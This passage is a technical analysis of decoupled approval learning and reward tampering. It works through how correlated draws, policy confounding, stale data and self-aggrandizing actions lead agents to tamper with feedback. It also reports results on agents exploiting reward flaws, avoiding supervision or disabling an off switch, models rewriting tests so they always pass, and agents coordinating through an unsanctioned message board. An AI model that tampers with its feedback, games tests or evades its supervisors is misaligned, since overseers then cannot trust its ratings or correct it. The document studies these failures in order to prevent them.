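Forbidding the agent from querying the action it executes produces the negative correlation described earlier when the agent has two actions to choose from. This trains the agent to tamper if tampering lowers all feedback. A designer might still adopt the rule because it sounds like a stricter form of decoupling, and Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled reinforcement learning in general as learning from feedback about state-action pairs other than the current one.

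The damage is smaller when the agent has many plausible actions. Suppose it chooses among n equally likely actions. One tampers with the feedback, lowering it by 10, and has an approval of 0. The others have an approval of 1. The agent draws a query and then redraws the executed action until the two differ. The tampering query always receives 0. Any other query coincides with tampering with probability 1/(n − 1), so it receives 1 − 10/(n − 1) on average. This rule therefore favors tampering when n is below 11. For a language model whose actions are long texts, exact repeats may be so rare that the rule hardly matters. The effect would be larger if the rule required the two texts to differ in meaning, or if training concentrated the policy on a few actions.

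The rule also has side effects that depend on which action the agent draws first. If a two-action agent has learned to choose the desired action 99% of the time and draws the query first, it will query the desired action and then have to execute the tampering action on 99% of training steps.

If the agent draws the executed action first, its behavior is normal but its queries no longer come from the policy. The score function no longer averages to zero, so even adding a constant to every rating affects training. At p = 0.9, the agent queries the desired action only 10% of the time, and the expected update without any corruption is +0.01 instead of +0.09. If the supervisor used ratings of 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, the update would be about −8.

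The fix is to let the queried and executed actions coincide. Discarding ratings from steps where they match creates the same correlation in the training data, because only mismatched pairs remain. Importance weighting can't correct for a strict ban on matches, since no weight can recover pairs that never occur. Allowing matches loses no supervision, although some ratings will concern the action the agent just took.

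### Vetoes and edits

A supervisor can create the same kind of link by using the query's rating to decide what the agent may do. Suppose the supervisor rates the query before the agent acts, but the agent's action can still alter the recorded rating, for instance by changing a log. If the supervisor blocks the executed action after every low-rated query, and queries that propose tampering are rated low, then the agent never acts on the steps where it queries tampering. If tampering lowers scores, this blocking prevents it from lowering the recorded ratings of those queries.

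Suppose instead that the supervisor tells the agent to execute any query that gets a high rating. In the running example this cuts the rate of tampering from 50% to 25%, but it still trains the agent to tamper. Desired queries now always come with a desired action and receive 1, while tampering queries still come with tampering half of the time and receive 5. The table compares the expected updates at p = 0.5:

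| Rule for the executed action | Update if tampering adds 10 | Update if tampering subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draw | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Always the action not queried | +2.75 | −2.25 |
| No action after a low-rated query | +1.5 | −1 |
| The query itself if it rates highly, otherwise an independent draw | −1 | +1.5 |
| Independent draw, with a veto on half of all tampering actions | +0.25 | +0.25 |

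The last row shows one repair. The queried and executed actions stay independent if the supervisor decides on vetoes by looking only at the proposed executed action, and not at the query or its rating. The proof still works if the executed action doesn't follow the agent's policy, as long as the query does. This repair takes extra review, because the supervisor must judge the executed action separately. The alternative is to finalize the rating before the agent acts, as in human-in-the-loop approval.

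These calculations assume that the agent learns only from the rating of its query. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied how ordinary reinforcement learning agents respond when something changes their actions. Their model adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before letting it act in another.

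They found that the response depends on the learning algorithm. In one experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. The reward had a flaw, so that exploiting it earned 1 more than completing the task properly in either setting. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation, and if it exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each one learned the same policy every time:

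- Q-learning, which values future steps as if the agent will take the best available action, chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The supervisor kept catching it.
- Virtual Sarsa, which values future steps using actions drawn from the agent's policy, behaved the same way.
- Empirical Sarsa, which values future steps using the actions that were really executed, chose the simulation, where the supervisor did not intervene, and exploited the flaw there.
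- An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favors those with the most reward, completed the task properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

The first three algorithms differ only in how they value future steps. Decoupled approval uses a discount factor of zero, which removes that difference and Empirical Sarsa's incentive to avoid supervision. The evolution strategy's incentive to deceive the supervisor does not depend on how future steps are valued. Even when each agent trains by decoupled approval, a developer who trains several and keeps the one with the highest observed feedback is searching over whole policies, as the evolution strategy does, and may select one that tampers or has adapted to the vetoes.

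An algorithm that does not learn to resist a supervisor's modifications may also fail to learn to protect itself from damage. Langlois and Everitt tested one environment where a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it disabled an off switch, and another where drinking whisky earned a small reward but made later actions unreliable. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

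### Parallel runs that share a world

Training systems often run many copies of an agent at once. If the copies share part of their environment, such as a database of ratings, tampering in one run can corrupt feedback in all of them. This extra corruption is only noise and does not cause leakage, as long as each query is independent of every other run's executed action.

However, weak links between runs add up. Suppose tampering in any run adds 10 to the feedback in every run, and let ρ(i, j) be the coupling rate between run i's query and run j's executed action. Run i then optimizes true approval plus expected corruption multiplied by the sum of ρ(i, j) over all runs j. The threshold of 0.1 applies to this sum, so with 100 runs, an average coupling rate of 0.001 is enough to reach it.

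A small error in assigning seeds could create a much stronger link. Suppose run i uses seed i for its executed action and seed i + 1 for its query. The draws are independent within each run, so checking runs one at a time would find nothing wrong. But run 1's query has the same seed as run 2's executed action. Whenever those runs are in the same state, run 1 queries the same action that run 2 executes, so the coupling rate between them is 1. Including the run number and the purpose of the draw in every random-number key prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

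Runs can also become linked by communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The case shows that isolation between runs can fail in practice, although it did not involve a decoupled approval system.

Leakage can come from messages that training omits or from shared plans that training reinforces. A message does not cause leakage if it is part of the recorded context and the update conditions on it without also training it. Giving each run a separate copy of the world also removes the corruption that the runs would otherwise share, but it takes more computing resources and may be impossible if the agents use a live service.

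If the runs must share a world, comparing ratings can cancel the corruption. Suppose two runs in the same state draw their queries independently, and the same corruption C affects both ratings. The difference between the ratings is

[δ(s, k₁) + C] − [δ(s, k₂) + C] = δ(s, k₁) − δ(s, k₂).

C cancels out of the difference between the two ratings, even if one of the queries is a copy of an executed action. Multiplying this difference by the score function of k₁ gives the true approval gradient on average, because k₂ is independent of k₁. A single run could do the same by sending two queries per step, but this would require twice as many ratings. The cancellation is exact only if the corruption is the same for both ratings. It fails if one rating arrives before the tampering and the other after it, or if only one rating is capped at the maximum score.

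## The changing policy as a common cause

Separate random numbers can make the queried and executed actions independent at every step, but the actions can still be correlated over a whole training run because the same parameters generate both, and training keeps changing them. When the policy gives tampering a higher probability, the agent tampers more often and also queries tampering more often, whereas it rarely does either when that probability is low.

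This is confounding, a statistical link between two things that comes from a common cause, without either affecting the other. Here the common cause is the policy. Uesato and colleagues found that confounding can lead a decoupled agent to tamper even when the agent draws its two actions independently and the corruption does not depend on the query. The numbers in this section were derived for the running example, except those from their experiment and a similar one by another group.

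### A correlation that appears only across steps

Suppose training alternates between two phases of equal length. The agent tampers on 95% of steps in the first phase and on 5% in the second. Within each phase it draws the query and the executed action independently from the same policy.

| Phase | Average feedback, desired query | Average feedback, tampering query |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering on 95% of steps | 10.5 | 9.5 |
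| Tampering on 5% of steps | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both phases pooled | 1.95 | 9.05 |

The desired action's average rating is higher by 1 in each phase, which matches the true approval gap. But 95% of the tampering queries fall in the first phase, when most ratings are inflated, so their pooled average is 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 9.05. Only 5% of the desired queries fall in that phase, so their pooled average is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.95. The pooled ratings therefore make tampering look better by 7.1. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups reverses a comparison that holds in each of them.

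The policy acts here like the hidden context that can link two draws within a step, and the same formula gives the equivalent coupling rate. The desired action's probability has a variance of 0.2025 across the phases, and dividing by 0.25 gives ρ = 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.1. Unlike a hidden context, which a developer may not know about, the current policy is always available to the training system. Whether confounding does harm depends on whether the learning algorithm uses that information.

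An algorithm that averages ratings across phases ignores which phase each rating came from. This can happen with a reward model, a network trained to predict the supervisor's ratings and then used in place of the supervisor. If it learned from a log of queries and ratings from both phases, it would predict about 9 for tampering and 2 for the desired action. A policy trained on those predictions would learn to tamper, even if the agent could no longer interfere with the reward model. Giving the model the phase as an extra input, and comparing actions only within a phase, would recover the gap of 1.

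### Decoupled approval Q-learning

Q-learning also averages ratings over time. It keeps an estimated value Q(s, k) for each action k in each state s and mostly chooses the action with the highest value, rather than adjusting probabilities directly. When the discount factor is zero, as in approval learning, this value is a running average of the ratings for that action.

The decoupled version from Uesato and colleagues uses ε-greedy policies, which choose a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Let M(s) be the number of visits to state s so far, and α₀ a small constant. One step runs as follows:

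1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw the executed action from an ε-greedy policy with ε = 1/M(s), so that exploration fades as visits accumulate.
3. Independently draw the query k from a second ε-greedy policy, π_K, which uses the same values. Its ε also starts at 1/M(s) but never falls below α₀ times the number of actions.
4. Carry out the executed action and receive the corrupted approval of k.
5. Set the step size α = α₀ / (M(s) × π_K(k | s)).
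6. Update the value: Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, k) + α × (observed feedback).

The importance weighting in line 5 divides each update by the query's probability, π_K(k | s), so that frequently sampled actions do not count for more. If the agent queries one action 95% of the time and the other 5%, a rating of the rarer action gets a step 19 times as large. Each action's average step size is then its query probability times α, which equals α₀/M(s) for every action.

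The lower limit on ε in line 3 keeps every action's query probability at or above α₀, so the division never produces a step size above 1. The limit applies only to queries, which are harmless in themselves, so the agent can keep asking about tampering indefinitely while it tampers less and less.

Proposition 9 describes the expected update. Let c̄ be the average corruption under the current policy. If corruption is additive and query-independent, then

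expected change in Q(s, k) = (α₀/M(s)) × [δ(s, k) + c̄ − Q(s, k)].

Both α₀/M(s) and c̄ are the same for every query, so c̄ drops out of the comparison between two actions:

expected change in the value gap = (α₀/M(s)) × [approval gap − value gap].

The formal definition of aligned update incentives refers to a policy's parameters, so it does not fit Q-learning well. Uesato and colleagues offer a counterpart for Q-learning, which requires that if the supervisor prefers one action to another, either the Q-values already rank the preferred action higher or the expected update raises its value relative to the other's.

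Proposition 10 states that the difference between any two actions' values converges, with probability 1, to the difference in their true approval. The proof adapts a standard convergence argument for Q-learning. The step sizes must sum to infinity so that learning never stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum so that noise dies out. Steps of α₀/M(s) satisfy both conditions in any state that the agent keeps visiting. The random part of each update must also have bounded variance and average to zero. Corruption enters the difference in values multiplied by the difference between the two actions' step sizes, which the weighting makes zero on average.

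The proposition guarantees only the gaps between the values, which are enough to rank the actions. The values themselves may share an offset. The proof requires a finite table with a separate entry for each state and action, so it does not extend to neural networks.

### What happens without the weighting

In Appendix D of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed the division by the query probability and ran the algorithm on the two-action example, with both actions' values starting at 5. Tampering had the higher value on almost all steps. The desired action's value rose slowly until it overtook tampering's, then dropped suddenly, and the pattern repeated.

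Without the weighting, each action's expected change is proportional to how often the agent queries it:

expected change in Q(s, k) = α × π_K(k | s) × [δ(s, k) + c̄ − Q(s, k)].

The average corruption c̄ now has a different multiplier for each action and no longer cancels. To see how this produces the rise and drop, suppose the agent keeps one value per action, uses a fixed step size of 0.1, and queries and executes its highest-valued action 95% of the time.

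While tampering has the higher value, tampering queries receive 9.5 on average, and tampering's value settles there. Desired queries receive 10.5, so the desired action's value rises toward that level, but slowly, because the agent makes such a query only once in 20 steps. When the desired action's value reaches, say, 9.6, the agent switches to the desired action. Almost all corruption stops at once, and the next desired query will probably receive a rating of 1, which lowers the value to 0.9 × 9.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.74. The agent has hardly queried tampering in the meantime, so tampering's value is still about 9.5, and the agent switches back. The desired action needs about six more queries, or 120 steps, to regain the lead and then loses it in one or two steps, so tampering is ahead about 99% of the time.

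Weighting removes the asymmetry. While the agent mostly tampers, the desired action's value rises as readily as tampering's, and its target is higher by 1. When the agent switches to the desired action, both values fall together and the desired action's value remains higher.

The slow rise also fits a more general result from Bell and colleagues (2021), which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes. In environments whose rewards depend directly on the agent's policy, agents that learn action values can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions still look best once the agent is following it. Tampering is not ratifiable in the running example, because desired queries receive 1 more than tampering queries while the agent tampers. The unweighted learner therefore keeps leaving the tampering policy,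 but it returns so quickly that it still spends nearly all its time there.

Uesato and colleagues also gave the Q-learning algorithms the same 100-run test as the policy gradient version, drawing the starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The table gives the share of runs in which each algorithm favored the desired action more than 80% of the time:

| Algorithm | Share of runs |
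|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with weighting | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without weighting | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |

With weighting, the desired action was ahead more than half of the time in every run. Individual runs settled on either the desired action or tampering, so the 15% does not come from undecided agents. The action an unweighted agent settled on depended on where it started.

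In a separate demonstration, the desired action started with a value of 0 and tampering started with a value of −1. The unweighted agent learned the desired behavior, while ordinary approval Q-learning began tampering immediately. An ordinary agent receives an inflated rating for tampering the first time it tries it. A decoupled agent receives one only if it queries tampering and executes it on the same step, which happens on average once in 400 steps if each has a 5% probability. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling could therefore help even without full correction, particularly if checks in the training environment make tampering rare at the start.

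The level of the starting values can matter as much as their order. In the simplified model, if the values start at 0 for the desired action and −1 for tampering, they move towards 1.5 and 0.5, and their order never changes. If they start at 6 and 5 instead, the desired action's value falls quickly towards 1.5, drops below tampering's, and sets off the cycle of slow rises and sudden drops. Designers sometimes start all values high to encourage exploration, but without the weighting this would favor tampering.

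The same mechanism can mislead a learner even when there is no supervisor to tamper with. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it could not observe. Cooperating reduced the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should have learned to defect. A plain policy gradient algorithm did, but Q-learning with ε = 0.1 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

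Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step. Q-learning therefore credits the current action with a reward that the previous one earned. If an agent cooperates 95% of the time in one phase and 5% in another, the average reward over the pooled phases is −0.095 for cooperating and −0.405 for defecting, even though defecting earns 0.5 more within each phase.

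Context swapping, the paper's proposed remedy, rotates several learners through copies of the environment, so each receives the consequences of another's previous action. It largely removed the unwanted cooperation in this test but did not work well in the paper's simulation of news recommendation. Decoupled approval could similarly pair one agent's query with another agent's executed action. This would break the link only if the two policies changed independently, but two agents that learn from the same corrupted ratings may well drift towards tampering at the same time.

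### When shared parameters do no harm

The policy gradient version of decoupled approval has no separate weighting step because the score function already includes the weighting. The gradient of log π(k | s) is the gradient of π(k | s) divided by π(k | s), so rare queries get larger updates.

If the agent learns only from fresh ratings and uses the exact gradient, a changing policy causes no leakage. The original proof applies at every step, however the parameters reached their current values. Corruption can still move the parameters at random, but on average it never moves them towards tampering. A log of the whole run might still show an average rating of 9.05 for tampering queries and 1.95 for desired ones. This correlation arises because the policy changed and tampering raised the ratings. It isn't evidence of leakage, because the algorithm never compares ratings from different phases.

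Some routine engineering choices, such as gradient clipping, make the gradient inexact. Clipping limits the size of an update to keep training stable. Suppose the agent chooses the desired action only 10% of the time. The score function is then 0.9 for a desired query and −0.1 for a tampering query, and the cancellation relies on the rare desired queries getting nine times the weight. Clipping each individual update to a size of 1 shrinks the large updates from desired queries and leaves those from tampering queries unchanged. The expected update then changes from +0.09 to about −0.71, which favours tampering.

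Subtracting the average feedback before clipping almost entirely fixes the problem in this case, bringing the expected update back to about +0.09. Averaging over a large batch before clipping also helps, because most of the corruption then cancels before the limit is applied.

### Stale data

Many training systems train on old data, either from a replay buffer (a store of past experience) or because the machines that collect data run a slightly older version of the policy. In both cases, the agent samples its query from the older policy but uses the current policy's score function in the update, so the score no longer averages to zero.

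For example, suppose the old policy tampered 90% of the time and the current one tampers 50% of the time. In the old data, desired queries received 10 on average and tampering queries received 9. Under the current policy the score function is +0.5 for a desired query and −0.5 for a tampering query. Without any correction, the expected update to the log-odds of the desired action is

0.1 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 9 × 0.5 = −3.55.

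This pushes the policy strongly towards tampering, even though the supervisor's ratings favor the desired action and the two draws were independent. Multiplying each update by the query's current probability divided by its old probability corrects this. The weights are 5 for a desired query and 5/9 for a tampering query, and the expected update becomes +0.25, the same as with fresh data. The executed action needs no weight because its distribution affects only the average corruption, which cancels once the weighted score function averages to zero.

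The uncorrected update pushes the policy towards whichever action the old policy queried most, because almost every rating is positive. If the old policy had tampered only 10% of the time, the expected update would have been +0.85, towards the desired action. But a small drift in the wrong direction is enough to do harm. If the old policy tampered on 55% of steps and the current one on 50%, the expected update is −0.05, towards tampering.

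Subtracting the average feedback helps when all the data come from one old policy, because the average corruption is then the same for every query. In the first example, subtracting 9.1 changes the uncorrected update from −3.55 to +0.09.

Decoupling stops working when a buffer mixes data from several policies. Suppose half of the data come from a policy that tampered 90% of the time and half from one that tampered 10% of the time. The pooled average feedback is 8.2 for tampering queries and 2.8 for desired ones, the same as for two hidden contexts with these probabilities. The expected update is −1.35, whether or not the system subtracts the overall average.

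The weights must also use the probability each query had when it was drawn, so the system has to store that probability at the time. In this buffer, half of all queries are about tampering, which matches the current policy. Weights computed from the buffer's overall proportions would therefore all equal 1 and correct nothing. Weights based on the stored probabilities bring the expected update back to +0.25.

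Exact weights make training noisier, since a few rare queries receive very large updates. Capping the weights, as many systems do, brings back some of the leakage. In the example with one old policy and no baseline, capping the weights at 1.2 gives an expected update of −1.65.

### States that a network cannot tell apart

A neural network can mix data from different states, as a buffer mixes data from different policies. Suppose a Q-learning agent visits two states equally often and the approval gap is 1 in both. If the network hardly distinguishes the states, an update in one changes the values in the other by almost the same amount.

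The agent can still behave very differently in the two states. An ε-greedy policy depends only on which action has the higher value, however small the difference. If tampering is slightly ahead in the first state and slightly behind in the second, an agent with ε = 0.2 tampers 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. The network learns from the pooled ratings, which average 8.2 for queries about tampering and 2.8 for queries about the desired action. Tampering's value therefore rises well above the desired action's, and the agent soon prefers to tamper in both states.

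Dividing by each query's probability in the state where the agent made it would bring the pooled averages to 5 and 6 and restore the correct gap. This assumes that the network averages its data as a table would. In a real network, a rating for one action can change the value of another, and a rare query with a large weight can make the values overshoot. Uesato and colleagues mention a weaker correction with neural networks as one possible reason decoupled Q-learning tampered somewhat more than the policy gradient version in their 3D experiments.

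An exact policy gradient does not leak in this situation. A policy network that cannot tell the states apart gives each action the same probability in both. If it can tell them apart, the probabilities differ, but the score function still averages to zero within each state, so the average corruption in each state cancels separately. This kind of error would require another component that learns action values from pooled ratings and passes them to the policy.

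### The argument from causal paths

Causal influence diagrams give a precise way to check the argument that a decoupled agent never needs a correction, since its queries have no effect on corruption. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these graphs to represent an agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximizes) and the other variables in its environment. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can directly affect the second, while an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

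They define an instrumental control incentive by supposing that a variable X responds as if the agent had made a different decision, while every other effect of its actual decision stays the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this could change its expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

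Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply this criterion to tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing its reward process only if that process lies on a directed path from its actions to its reward. They stress that a diagram can rule out such a goal but cannot show that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

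In a diagram of one step of decoupled approval, an arrow leads from the query to the observed feedback. A separate chain leads from the executed action through the new state and its corruption to the same feedback. No arrow leads from the query to the corruption. The argument that the agent has no incentive to tamper then has four premises:

1. Training optimizes the agent's choice of query.
2. The query has no causal effect on corruption.
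3. An agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything that its decision cannot affect.
4. If the agent has no instrumental control incentive on corruption, training will not favor an action because of corruption.

It follows that training will not favor tampering on account of the higher ratings it brings.

Appendix D is a counterexample to premise 4. Unweighted Q-learning updates only the value of the queried action, the query has no effect on corruption, and Everitt and colleagues proved premise 3. The agent still learns to tamper in most runs. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is about optimal policies, and the best query in this example is still the desired action. But Q-learning has to estimate the value of each query from experience, and the theorem does not guarantee that those estimates will be correct.

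The unweighted algorithm estimates how high the feedback was when the agent happened to query an action. What it needs is how high the feedback would be if something made the agent query that action while its policy stayed the same. The two differ because of a path that does not follow the arrows from the query:

query ← policy → executed action → corruption.

*Agent Incentives* also uses d-separation, a standard rule, to decide when such a path can carry a statistical link. A path through a common cause is open unless we condition on that cause. The path is therefore closed at a single step with a known policy, but averaging over many steps with different policies opens it. Importance weighting removes the path's effect on the comparison between queries.

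Premise 4 would still fail if it referred to intentions instead of incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines when an agent intentionally causes an outcome and proves that intent, like an incentive, requires a directed path from the decision through the outcome to the utility. By that criterion, an agent that chooses only queries does not intend the corruption, but unweighted training still teaches it to tamper.

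Premise 1 is also open to question. Training changes the policy's parameters, which determine both the executed action and the query. *Agent Incentives* allows the choice of a whole policy to count as a single decision. If the policy is the decision, a directed path leads from it through the executed action and the corruption to the feedback, so the criterion permits an incentive to tamper.

That incentive exists in the running example. If p is the probability of the desired action, the average observed feedback is p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 9p, which is highest when the agent always tampers. Following the full gradient of this average gives an expected update of −9p(1 − p), the same as ordinary approval learning. Decoupled approval gives +p(1 − p) because its update includes the effect of changing the query but not the effect of changing the executed action.

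Methods that compare whole policies count both effects. In the prisoner's dilemma test, Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, which runs many learners and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The learners often cooperated, even though each was myopic on its own and even when replacement happened after every step. They suggest that the selection was responding to the correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous action.

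One way to defend the causal argument is to limit its conclusion to an ideal agent that chooses one query while its policy stays fixed. Such an agent gains nothing from corruption, and Appendix D does not contradict this. But a developer can't use this narrower claim to predict what a particular training algorithm will do.

The stronger version replaces premise 4 with a condition on the algorithm. Given the state and the current policy, corruption must be independent of the query, and adding the same amount to every rating must not change which action the expected update favors. The second requirement holds for policy gradients because the score function averages to zero, and for Q-learning because the weighting gives every action the same average step size. With this premise, the conclusion follows, and Propositions 7 and 9 prove it for the two algorithms. The causal diagram still helps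 identify which effects must be absent and which common causes the algorithm must account for, but it cannot show whether the update rule accounts for them. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges a related limitation, that causal diagrams cannot easily represent causal relationships that change over time.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "incentive". Everitt and colleagues define it by what an optimal policy would gain, while Uesato and colleagues define it by where training pushes the policy. Krueger and colleagues separate these ideas by calling an incentive present if a behavior would improve measured performance, and hidden if the learner acts as if the incentive were absent. In these terms, the incentive to tamper is present throughout Appendix D. Decoupling with importance weighting hides it, and removing the weighting reveals it even though the feedback function stays the same.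 Uesato and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell from the feedback function alone what an algorithm optimizes.

*Agent Incentives* gives an example of the same gap between a diagram and a learned estimate. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of each user's preferences. This removes the path from changed opinions to reward in the diagram. They warn that the model must predict clicks from the user's original opinions, not from opinions changed by earlier posts. If the model learned from users whom the system had already influenced, its predictions could reward manipulation even though the diagram has no such path.

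## Actions that raise the rating of themselves

Feedback can leak even when the queried and executed actions are perfectly independent. This happens when the corruption depends on which action the agent asks about, a possibility that the proof of decoupled approval excludes by assumption. Let C(a, k) be the average corruption when the agent executes action a and queries action k. With independent draws, the average corruption on queries about k is

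m(k) = Σ π(a | s) × C(a, k),

with the sum running over all executed actions a. If C(a, k) is the same for every k, so is m(k), and nothing leaks. Otherwise the leak depends on how often the agent executes each action, and therefore on the policy itself. The figures for decoupled approval below are again derivations from the published update rule, not experimental results.

### Self-aggrandizing states

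Everitt and colleagues described an earlier form of the problem in their 2017 work on corrupted rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false reading. They call a corrupt state "self-aggrandising" if its observed reward is much higher than its true reward. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward.

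Their impossibility result means the robot can't solve this by reasoning harder. If any kind of corruption is possible, the shower's reward might be false, but so might the reward for baking cakes. Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states in which an agent that maximizes observed reward does almost as badly as possible. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones also does almost as badly as possible, because it has no data to distinguish a false high reward from a real one.

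Their remedy is decoupled reinforcement learning. In each state, the agent observes the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. Some rewards may be unobservable from some states. They assume that the designers have made a set of states safe, meaning that every reward observed from them is true, and that at most q of the remaining states ever give a false observation. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. They prove that it can then learn the true reward function in a finite expected number of steps if every state s′ meets at least one of two conditions:

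- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

Under the first condition, the agent can trust the safe observation. Under the second, at most q observations are false, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With two observations and at most one corrupt state, the agent can still learn the truth if the two agree. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only when there is no corruption, since the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state.

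Decoupled approval also collects ratings of an action under different circumstances, but it averages them instead of taking a vote. If the agent executes tampering on 90% of steps, 90% of the ratings of tampering come from steps on which the agent tampered. A vote would count each executed action once. With three possible actions, at most one of which corrupts the ratings, a designer could average a query's ratings separately for each executed action and take the median of the three averages. This would recover the true approval under any policy that keeps trying all three actions. It would not work for a language model whose actions are long texts that it almost never repeats.

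The counterpart of a safe state is an executed action that the designer knows to be harmless. Training could use only the ratings from steps on which the agent executed such an action. If the queried and executed actions are drawn independently, this selection doesn't change the distribution of queried actions, so the cancellation still holds, though the other ratings are discarded.

### The tipping point

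Uesato and colleagues apply the idea to actions. A self-aggrandizing action can increase the observed feedback specifically for queries about that same action. For example, the agent might edit the supervisor's guidelines to recommend what it has just done, or the supervisor might see the action appear to succeed.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding environment in which a language model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that defines the problem and the file that tests the answer. One model learned to change the target to match an expression it could compute, and another learned to replace the test with one that always passes. Both were trained without decoupling, on the results of their own actions. But if a decoupled system used the edited files to score a separate query, the changed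 target would favor queries that gave a matching expression, whereas the replaced test would pass every query.

To calculate the effect, suppose that executing the tampering action in the running example adds L to queries about tampering and nothing to queries about the desired action. Let t be the probability that the agent tampers, which is 1 − p in the earlier notation. With independent draws, a tampering query coincides with executed tampering a fraction t of the time, so it gains L × t on average. The expected update towards the desired action is

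t(1 − t) × (approval gap − L × t).

With an approval gap of 1 and L = 10, the direction changes at t = 0.1:

| Probability of tampering | Average feedback, desired query | Average feedback, tampering query | Expected update (before step size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.009 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.024 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | −1 |

Below 0.1, training makes tampering rarer, which further reduces the corruption on tampering queries. Above 0.1, each increase in tampering strengthens the corruption that caused it. The outcome therefore depends on the starting policy, whereas under query-independent corruption with correlated draws, the starting policy affects only the speed of learning.

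Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe a similar problem in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced with a new version. They consider agents that learn a model of the reward from data they can corrupt. If every way of corrupting the data lowers predicted reward, the agent is at a local optimum without corruption and may stay there. They see corrupt data as dangerous mainly when it is self-reinforcing, so that the learned model keeps favoring policies that corrupt the data. They also argue that a plain reward signal will almost never produce an optimum without corruption, since reward can rise as soon as the agent finds a way to corrupt it. Ordinary approval learning has the same problem, since its expected update points towards tampering however rare tampering is at the start.

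If a developer selects among whole policies, the tipping point moves to a tampering probability of 0.05. A policy that tampers with probability t receives an average feedback of 1 − t + 10t², which is lowest at t = 0.05. Above that value, small changes that raise the average also make tampering more likely.

An action can gain the same advantage by lowering the ratings of other actions. If executed tampering subtracts 10 from the ratings of desired queries and does not change those of tampering queries, the difference between the two averages is again 1 − 10t, so the tipping point is still t = 0.1.

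### Adding correlation

In the copying model, a tampering query coincides with executed tampering with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)t, so training reinforces tampering when

L × [ρ + (1 − ρ)t] > approval gap.

Correlation uses up part of the margin before the policy has any effect:

| Coupling rate ρ | Tipping point for the probability of tampering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
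| 0.08 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | none: training favors tampering from any start |

At ρ = 0.05, query-independent corruption would only halve the speed of learning. With an action that raises its own rating, the same coupling rate nearly halves the range of starting policies that training improves. A policy that tampers on 7% of steps would improve under independent draws but get worse at ρ = 0.05.

Correlation has the opposite effect on an action that lowers its rivals' ratings. Copying makes the agent less likely to tamper while querying the desired action, so at ρ = 0.05 the tipping point rises slightly, to 0.105. If the agent draws the query first, forbidding it from executing the action it queries removes the leak from an action that raises its own rating, because the agent never tampers while querying that action. But with two actions, the ban makes the agent tamper during every query about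 the desired action, which is the worst case when tampering lowers rivals' ratings. A designer who doesn't know what form the corruption will take can't rely on either kind of correlation.

### The conjecture that rarity is enough

Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupled approval may keep its guarantees under much weaker assumptions. They propose showing that update incentives stay aligned with high probability if the agent is unlikely enough to select a self-aggrandizing action at each step. They suspect this could explain why decoupled approval might avoid tampering where their assumption about corruption fails, including in their own 3D environments, but they leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

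The running example supports the conjecture on average. If L, ρ and the approval gap stay fixed, the expected update moves a policy that starts below the tipping point further below it.

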